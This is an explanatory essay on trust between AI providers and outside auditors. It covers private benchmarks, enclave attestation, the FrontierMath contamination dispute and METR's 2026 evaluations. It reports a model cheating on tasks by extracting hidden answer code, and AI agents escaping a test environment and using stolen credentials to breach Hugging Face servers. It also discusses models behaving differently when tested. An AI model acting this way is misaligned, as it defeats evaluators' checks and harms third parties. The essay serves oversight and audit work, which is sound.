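# Trust between AI model providers and external auditors

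## What each side of an AI audit takes on trust

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, an outside body examines the model and often the company behind it. Audits matter because the most capable models are closed. The public can send them questions and read the answers, but cannot inspect how they work or learn what their owners know about their faults.

Three parties have a stake in an audit. The *provider* is the company that owns and runs the model. The *auditor* is the outside body that tests the model or checks the provider's safety claims. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on the result without having seen the audit, such as an insurer, a regulator or a hospital that buys access to the model.

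*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that an audit may combine. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for example a provider's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures a property of a model or a company, for example how many questions about dangerous chemistry the model answers correctly. The paper uses the word "audit" only for work that draws on non-public information, so a test that any customer could run on the public product does not count.

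In their scheme, the audit report sets out the scope of the work and anything left out, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. The provider's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, may read the full text, while everyone else gets a redacted version or a summary. The conclusions tend to be narrow. In one of their sample conclusions, an auditor who tested a system for three weeks through the provider's public-style interface found no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A longer test, or one with deeper access, might have found some. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly describes independent evaluations as snapshots of a system, and considers the science too young for them to certify that the system is safe.

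Fuller disclosure helps a reader judge such a result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. A party relying on the audit can read these disclosures but may have no way to confirm them. A *trust assumption* is anything that must be true of a person, an organisation or a device for the audit result to hold, but that the relying party cannot check.

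Brundage and colleagues built a scale of four assurance levels around the same idea. At the lowest, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, in an audit that lasts a few weeks or months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, the auditor works mainly from direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The third adds years of continuous monitoring and assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Only the fourth would withstand a company determined to cheat, and it relies on special hardware and cryptographic records. In January 2026, they judged that existing practice reached the lowest level at best and that the upper two were not yet feasible. At higher levels, fewer of the assumptions concern the provider and more concern the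 auditor and the equipment.

### The conflict over secrets

Testing a model requires putting the model and the test questions on the same computer, which someone must own.

The model usually runs on the provider's machines. The auditor sends it questions and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a channel for outside software. The provider's machines must process each question to answer it, so the provider can read it too. This is a problem if the questions form a *private benchmark*, a set that the auditor keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, has published a guide for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping questions or answers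 private because a model that has trained on a test may score higher than it would on unseen material.

The alternative is to run the test on the auditor's own machines, which requires the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the provider publishes the weights, the auditor can download them. Providers of closed models have good reason to refuse to share theirs, because anyone with a copy can run the model, with or without its safeguards. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received a readable copy of a leading closed model's weights to protect a benchmark.

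*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this conflict formally. The provider is M, for model owner, and the auditor is E, for external evaluator. Each side has a private set, P, of information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set, R, of information it needs from the other to carry out or permit the audit. If P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> is not empty, the auditor needs something the provider wants to hide, which creates a privacy problem. If P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is also not empty, the problem is mutual. Information here includes weights, documents and assurances, such as the assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

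The table below gives the main items that they place in these sets.

| Information | Who guards it, and why | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and other internals | Provider: training costs tens of millions of dollars, and a thief could misuse the model | Auditor: to run stronger tests, such as an automated search for inputs that defeat the safeguards |
| Architecture and training methods | Provider: competitors could copy them | Auditor: to form ideas about why the model behaves as it does |
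| Training data | Provider: cost, privacy law and possible copyright claims | Auditor: to tell reasoning from recall |
| Exact model version | Provider: an identifier may give away technical details, and vagueness leaves room to swap versions | Auditor: to know which model the result describes |
| A version without safeguards | Provider: a leak would help people to misuse it | Auditor: to measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed |
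| Test questions and scoring methods | Auditor: a provider that knows them could train for them, and some contain dangerous information | Provider: to be sure that the auditor stays within agreed limits |

The last row is less obvious than the others, because a provider has no direct need to read the test questions. But the provider does want to know that the auditor, who often has permission to attempt things that would get an ordinary customer banned, is doing only what the two sides agreed and has sound security. The easiest way to find out is to watch the auditor, which reveals the questions.

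Scoring methods need protection even when the test questions stay hidden. If a provider knows that an auditor will judge a harmful-message filter by the share of harmful messages it catches, the provider can raise that share by making the filter flag nearly everything, which makes it worse at its job. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in certain cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls whenever no test was under way. Those inputs matched the published test procedure exactly. An AI provider would not need such elaborate software, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and the system never leaves its control.

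The main finding is that the auditor's privacy is less protected than the provider's. Current practice is part of the evidence. When an auditor tests a model through an API, the provider can see all of the auditor's activity, and the auditor has only the provider's word that nobody is logging it. Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise to delete what customers send, but it was unclear whether auditors received this promise or how anyone could confirm that the provider had kept it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, responded by setting aside a "semi-private" set of questions for models behind an API and keeping their fully private set away from such models. Auditors also had little power to demand more protection, because access was voluntary and a provider that disliked the terms could refuse it.

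They also draw on a review of proposals for secure auditing. One proposal required the provider to read and approve all of the auditor's code. Two used cryptographic proofs but assumed the provider could see the whole audit. Another kept every test on the provider's servers. An early trial with special hardware did try to protect the auditor's privacy, but in exchange it revealed the model's architecture.

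This argument rests on incentives and does not depend on a record of providers stealing tests. The review covers only a handful of proposals, and later work has gone further. But the asymmetry it describes exists because the model runs on the provider's computer, and it remains even when the provider is honest, since an auditor using the API cannot tell an honest provider from a dishonest one.

There are two serious objections to giving auditors more privacy. One is that nobody can judge the quality of tests they cannot see. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a public body could accredit auditors, or that the degree of secrecy could vary with the danger of the material. The other objection is that secrecy makes tests worse. After the evaluator now known as METR examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped it find more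 concerning behaviour had they known its approach. The reply is that a provider can share what it knows about its model without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. That seems right for a benchmark of fixed questions, but it is less convincing for open-ended probing, where most of the skill is knowing what to try next.

### Six trust assumptions

Secrecy is only part of what each side takes on trust. An audit can keep every secret and still mislead, if the provider submits the wrong model or the auditor asks the wrong questions. Six assumptions cover the ground. Three of them concern the provider:

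- *Deployed model*: the provider supplies the model that it really deploys.
- *No retention*: the provider does not keep the tests or train on them.
- *No suppression*: the provider does not suppress the findings.

The other three concern the auditor:

- *Faithful testing*: the auditor runs the agreed test and reports the result truthfully.
- *Confidentiality*: the auditor keeps the provider's secrets.
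- *Sound judgement*: the auditor chooses and judges the tests competently and independently.

The *deployed model* assumption can fail without any change to the weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new filter, different hidden instructions or access to an extra tool can alter a system's risks, and that providers often make such changes. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks providers for versions as close as possible to the one they will release and discloses which configurations it received, but it still depends on the provider to supply the right one.

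Research on a related problem, in which a provider sells one model and secretly serves a cheaper one, illustrates how hard the assumption is to check from outside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the advertised model as a probability distribution, P<sub>spec</sub>(y|x), over possible answers y to a prompt x, and the actual service as another, P<sub>actual</sub>(y|x). The provider is honest if the two match, but the customer has to judge this from a sample of answers alone. Outside auditors are hardly better off. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only a fixed user interface, after the fact, and cannot control how the provider samples answers or what it logs.

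A provider can also cheat by sending only a fraction of requests to a substitute model, which cannot be detected from any single answer. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies this case. Its method relies on a difference in patterns: honest changes in settings shift a whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stay unusual for the advertised model. The study collected 143,955 responses from commercial services and reports that other detection methods, when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings, had no power to detect a 10 per cent substitution from 200 requests. Such methods need to know how probable each answer is under the advertised model. Anyone can calculate this for an open model, but for a closed model an auditor needs a copy or the provider's help, which brings back the original difficulty.

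The usual safeguard for *no retention* is a promise from the provider. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside assessors of GPT-5 zero data retention "where needed". Auditors can look for signs of a broken promise afterwards. SecureBio plants canary strings, unusual snippets of text whose appearance elsewhere shows that a test has leaked. It reports only summary scores, so that a provider cannot work on particular tasks, and it holds back a separate set of questions to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones others have seen. On a closed model, however, the held-back questions must normally pass through the provider's interface too, so this check also depends on the provider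 keeping its promise.

The *no suppression* assumption depends on who controls publication. Under the terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the contract excerpts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the work that assessors produce by using them. Assessors therefore need the company's written approval to disclose a damaging result about an unreleased model. OpenAI names three outside assessments that were published after such a review, including METR's report on GPT-5, so it does not block everything. Under SecureBio's rules, by contrast, a developer may point out confidential business information but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect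 its conclusions. Because a relying party sees only what was published, it cannot distinguish an audit that found nothing from one whose findings were never published.

*Faithful testing* is the assumption that outsiders most easily overlook, because discussions of audits tend to present auditors as the honest party. An auditor could skip difficult questions, substitute others, mark answers carelessly or report the best of several runs. The standard remedies are to register the method before the test and to document it fully enough for a second auditor to repeat it. Both work best when they are public. The second auditor needs the questions to repeat a test exactly, so keeping them secret to protect the benchmark from the provider also makes it harder for other auditors to check the first auditor's work.

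*Confidentiality* mostly protects the provider, which backs it with non-disclosure agreements, liability for breaches and sometimes a monitored laptop or a supervised room. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from a group that builds privacy software, says it is almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it. This has an indirect but large effect on audits, because a provider that doubts an auditor's discretion will offer less access.

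That leaves *sound judgement*, which requires competence and independence. Competence means, above all, choosing a test that measures what the auditor says it measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability before they start, to avoid tests on which all the leading models already score near the top, and to compare automatic marking with human marking on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who do too little to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them. Independence depends largely on money. OpenAI and SecureBio both rule out payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract or for continued access. They cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals,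 as warnings against auditors drawing most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules elsewhere often treat a client that brings in 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. A specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay under that threshold, because so few companies build leading models.

### How an enclave works

The two sides could resolve their conflict over secrets by giving the weights and the questions to a third party they both trust. OpenMined considers this almost impractical. In its example, a go-between for a hospital and a bank would have to understand both medicine and banking, and an organisation that does is likely to have interests in one or the other. AI has the same problem, because the firms best able to host a large model safely often build or sell models themselves.

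An *enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an attempt to replace the go-between with a machine. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and whose memory it encrypts. It is designed to guard against the computer's own operator. An ordinary cloud company can read anything in its machines' memory, and can claim to run one program while running another. An enclave should stop the company from reading the enclave's memory and reveal any false claim about which program is running there. Trask and colleagues explain the general scheme, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains in detail the version sold by the chip maker AMD.

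During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The maker publishes certificates confirming that the public keys belong to its chips. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip, provided that the secret numbers have not leaked and the maker has kept its own keys secure.

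When an enclave starts, the chip generates a new random key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The processor uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory before the data leaves the processor, so a cloud company employee with complete control of the surrounding software would find only scrambled data. The employee can still switch the machine off, because the design protects secrecy but does not guarantee service.

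*Measurement.* The enclave needs a way to identify its software, and for this it uses a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, in such a way that the same file always gives the same number and a change to a single byte gives a different one. In practice nobody can construct a second file to match a given hash. AMD's chip loads the enclave's starting software in blocks, called pages, and builds up a running hash:

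new hash = H(previous hash, hash of the page's contents, the page's address and settings)

Each step includes the one before, so the final number, called the *measurement*, depends on every byte and on the order in which the pages were loaded. It is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the enclave. In AMD's design, it covers the state at launch. It doesn't cover anything the enclave loads later, unless the measured software checks what is loaded.

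The chip puts the measurement into a short report and signs the report with its private key. This signed report, called an *attestation*, shows a remote reader which software a genuine chip has loaded into the enclave.

A dishonest operator might save an attestation from last month, when the enclave ran the proper software, and present it again today. To prevent this, the person checking sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the enclave must include in its attestation. An old attestation will contain the wrong number. The enclave also includes the public key for its encrypted connection, or a hash of that key. Otherwise, an operator could forward a genuine attestation from one machine while collecting the data on another.

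A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it stands for. With a reproducible build, the published source code always compiles to exactly the same bits, so anyone can build the program, calculate the expected measurement and compare. Even a differing date stamp in the compiled file changes the measurement. People who cannot run this check themselves may rely on someone who can, and one honest builder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

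Before sending data, each party runs its own checks, so neither has to take the other's word for any of this. It checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, using a copy of the maker's root key that it already holds, and that no certificate along the way has been revoked. It also checks that its own nonce is present, that the chip's internal software is recent, and that debugging, which would let the operator look inside, is off. It then compares the measurement with the expected value. The party sends its secrets only if everything matches, and it sends them over the connection that ends inside the enclave.

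The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for these guarantees to hold. It includes the chip and its internal software, the operating system inside the enclave and the program itself, and a serious flaw in any layer can undo the rest. Outsiders can rebuild the upper layers from source, but not the lowest ones, which the chip maker keeps closed. Asad and colleagues describe the result as "concentrated trust in one" party, the chip maker, though their list also includes whoever has physical possession of the machine. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves both through the chip maker's components and through physical access.

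In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. Yao solved the problem mathematically, but an enclave can also solve it. The millionaires agree on a short public program that accepts two balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave running it. Both request an attestation, check that the measurement matches the one they expect, and send in their balances. Each learns who is richer without learning the other's balance, and the company that owns the computer learns neither balance.

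In an audit, the provider's weights and the auditor's questions take the place of the two millionaires' balances, and the score is the answer. The enclave doesn't check that the millionaires enter their true balances. Similarly, a provider could load a better-behaved model than the one it deploys, and the enclave would protect and test that model without detecting the substitution.

The program's answers can also reveal private information. If one millionaire could run the program repeatedly with invented balances, each answer would halve the range in which the other's fortune might lie, and thirty runs would narrow a billion-dollar range to about one dollar. Programs for enclaves therefore need an *output limit*, a rule on what information may leave and how much. Here the program may give only one answer and must then shut down.

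The program matters most. If it announced the richer millionaire but also sent both balances to a stranger, the chip would still measure it, sign the report and produce a valid attestation. Asad and colleagues write that the measurement "is identity, not behavior". It establishes which program the enclave loaded, but not whether that program is safe, correct or honest. If the provider will not publish the source code, the measurement establishes only that some particular file is running. The millionaires are protected because they read and understood the program first. An auditor's marking program might mistakenly count every evasive answer as safe, and its attestation would still be valid.

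## FrontierMath and the test that the provider could read

Most AI tests run without enclaves, so their secrecy depends on what people have promised each other. FrontierMath is a well-documented example. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. The problems were unpublished, so no model should have been trained on them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and Epoch AI had them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or type them into shared online editors.

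On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. On the same day Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions of the paper did not include this acknowledgement.

### The agreement between Epoch AI and OpenAI

In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people working on the problems had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. Until around the time of o3's launch, the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to much of the data. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

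Epoch AI published the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the statements and solutions for all but a set of 50, which was still unfinished. For that set, it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

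Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. When it disclosed the partnership, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them. The agreement had never prevented Epoch AI from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so systematically.

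OpenAI and Epoch AI had only what Besiroglu called a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI reportedly said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who called on OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and any direct or indirect training on the problems.

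A company can benefit from a test indirectly, without training on it. Suppose its researchers build twenty small experimental models, run each one on the problems and develop the design that scores best. The problems never enter the training data, but they have influenced the choice of design, so the final score will probably overstate the model's ability. Several people who replied to the contractor's post considered this a greater danger than training on the problems, and a promise not to train on them would not rule it out.

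Others urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted this would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it had kept the promise, and people often train on data without noticing. The best reply was that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

### What the scores reveal about training

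Epoch AI has confirmed OpenAI's access and its own late disclosure. Nobody has established that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in December. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI had used a pre-release version in December and that the set of problems had since changed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI test, adds that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power available for each answer. The gap is therefore little evidence about training. It is more relevant to the *deployed model* assumption, because customers never received the system tested in December.

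A more direct check is to compare a model's score on a held-out set with its score on the problems OpenAI had seen. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the planned held-out set of 50 problems could not provide this check. OpenAI would have the problem statements, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps even the ones who wrote them. The arrangement did allow this. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently, but the April test contradicted this, at least for the released version.

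Epoch AI closed the gap in a harder extension of the benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch AI withholds both for the remaining 20. Epoch AI has since compared several OpenAI models' results on the two groups. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the withheld group. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers its successor.

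| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 (the original set) | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row shows a difference in the direction that cheating would produce, and it is weak evidence. With 53 problems in the smaller group, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. On Tier 4, the models did much better on problems OpenAI had never received. That counts against memorised solutions, but the withheld problems may simply be easier. Scores from a rival company's model, which has had access to neither group, would help distinguish these two explanations. None of these figures concerns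 o3, the model over which the argument began.

### FrontierMath in 2026

Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark on 12 June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42 per cent of the original problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. Companies and journalists had compared models on the flawed version for more than a year, which supports the objection that outsiders cannot judge the quality of tests they cannot see. The benchmark's page now states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

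By then models could solve nearly all the problems on the test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4, which matches 40 of the 41 non-public problems. At least 13 of the 20 problems withheld from OpenAI must have survived the revision. If OpenAI has not gained access to more problems since, the model solved all but at most one of those still withheld, and leaked solutions cannot explain that.

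With so few problems, a small change in the number solved also makes a large difference to the percentage score. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the same announcement and found that the Tier 4 score it gave for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, changed from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83, which correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and run.

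Epoch AI's newer benchmarks need much less secrecy. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, released in January 2026 with a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, began with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Anyone can read them, because no solution exists to leak. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and has committed to offering that access uniformly and giving no company exclusive rights. In September it added a set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

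The Open Problems set gives no score for comparing models, and each problem drops out once it is solved. The method also works only where a program can recognise a correct answer to a question that nobody has answered. A test of whether a model gives dangerous advice about chemistry has to rely on known answers, which need protecting.

### Contamination beyond one benchmark

*Contamination* means that test material is in a model's training data. It can happen without any secret agreement, because companies train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people copy and discuss test questions. A common way to look for it is to examine the probabilities a model assigns to each successive word. A model that was trained on a question tends to assign higher probabilities to its exact wording than to the wording of a new question of the same kind.

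Trask and colleagues cite two studies of contamination, the leaking of benchmark data into training. Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models and found strong evidence of it in roughly half, both in the first phase of training, on general text, and in the later phases that refine a model's behaviour. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination raises scores, and raises them more when more material has leaked or the model is larger. The effect of size is especially worrying for audits, which concentrate on the largest models. The studies suggest that a provider could break a promise not to train on a test without anyone there deciding to, and neither implies that the leaks were intentional.

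A score can mislead even when no question has leaked. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that one leading company had tested 27 private model variants there before publishing the top scorer.

If all 27 variants are equally good and each measured score equals the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ, choosing the highest score overstates the quality by about 2σ on average, although nobody has falsified anything. In practice the variants differ, so part of the winner's lead is real, and trying several versions before a release is ordinary engineering. But readers see one score and do not learn about the other 26. Certifying each run with special hardware would not solve this problem if the provider could still publish only its best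 run.

Companies usually contest such charges. In 2025 Meta denied inflating Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the public one. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. In the Astra case, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suggested that OpenAI might have re-run tests under different conditions to get higher scores. That remains a suspicion, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, found late changes unsurprising but wanted companies to report what they had altered.

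### Why nobody outside can check a no-logging promise

OpenAI could have copied the problems during testing even if Epoch AI had never handed any over, because its servers have to read each question. Copying doesn't change the answers the auditor receives, so those answers can't reveal it. An honest provider also cannot easily prove that it kept no copy, because it would have to rule out every log, backup and abuse-monitoring system, and an outsider cannot search them all. Trask and colleagues warn that test data could accidentally enter later training even where the provider has a contract and a system designed not to log.

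Epoch AI's software kept timing out when it tried to test GPT-5.2 Pro, so its staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the 20 withheld problems through OpenAI's servers in readable form. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept them, but Epoch AI has no way to check. If OpenAI did keep them, they would be less useful as a held-out set for its next model.

One participant in the 2025 discussion put the odds at at least two to one against a company extracting test questions from its logs, citing bad publicity, internal privacy rules and the risk of whistleblowers. The participant had become less confident over time because OpenAI's management seemed to be in disarray.

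Hardware can address this part of the problem. Google's double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model, for example, used an enclave to keep the questions from the provider. An enclave would not have helped anyone who relied on o3's score in December 2024, because Epoch AI had given OpenAI the FrontierMath problems under contract. A news report the month before had explained that the questions were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them, and readers had no reason to suspect that one company already had most of the answers. They were trusting OpenAI not to use the problems and Epoch AI to disclose who had them, but Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing this.

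## Auditors bound by contract at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Unlike Epoch AI in 2024, several auditors in 2026 published the terms on which providers gave them access, including the provider's powers over their reports. Their audits still depended on agreements between people, and no special hardware enforced those agreements. Several of the audits involved METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses the risk of losing control of them. METR's terms changed considerably between June and November.

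### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model through an API, along with a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before answering. METR also received a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire.

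The questionnaire came from a pilot earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved what non-public information it could disclose.

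METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. This was difficult because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR left the attempts out. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research, but this conclusion relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

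METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it reported that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, had explained that METR did not claim to have audited anything.

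The informal understanding held, but METR's main conclusion was reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block it. An alarming conclusion would have been a better test. METR would then have had only the understanding to rely on against OpenAI's legal right.

OpenAI also had to trust METR. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they discuss it by codename. METR (2026) later disclosed two security incidents that it considered near misses. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive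 information. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't stop an outside attacker, so the *confidentiality* assumption covers the auditor's computer security as well as its discretion.

### The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

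An outside investigator of such an incident needs records of what the agents did and people who can explain those records. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the conflicting explanations for the dismissals.

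OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust its work requires. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not describe the violations or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. A company with valuable and potentially dangerous secrets has good reason to enforce such policies, and employers often keep the details of disciplinary cases private.

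The researchers replied in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not finished doing so. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*.

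Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and Korbak received his explanation orally. Korbak may have told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, which OpenAI could call mishandling information even if he saw it as answering the auditor's questions. Nothing published so far establishes that this happened.

The dismissals bear on the *no suppression* assumption whichever account is right, because a finding can be lost well before the report is finished if an employee is afraid to answer a question. The three researchers wrote that their abrupt dismissals were making current staff afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI has since signed a new agreement with METR, so it did not end that work. But such an agreement does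 not by itself protect the employees who talk to the auditor, and a relying party cannot tell how freely they spoke.

### Why auditors wanted to work inside

An *embedded evaluator* is an auditor's employee who works inside the provider with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argued for this arrangement at the end of September. Its main example was the Hugging Face incident, in which the problem arose in development long before outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

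Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for looking beyond the final version:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public can. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning.
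- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

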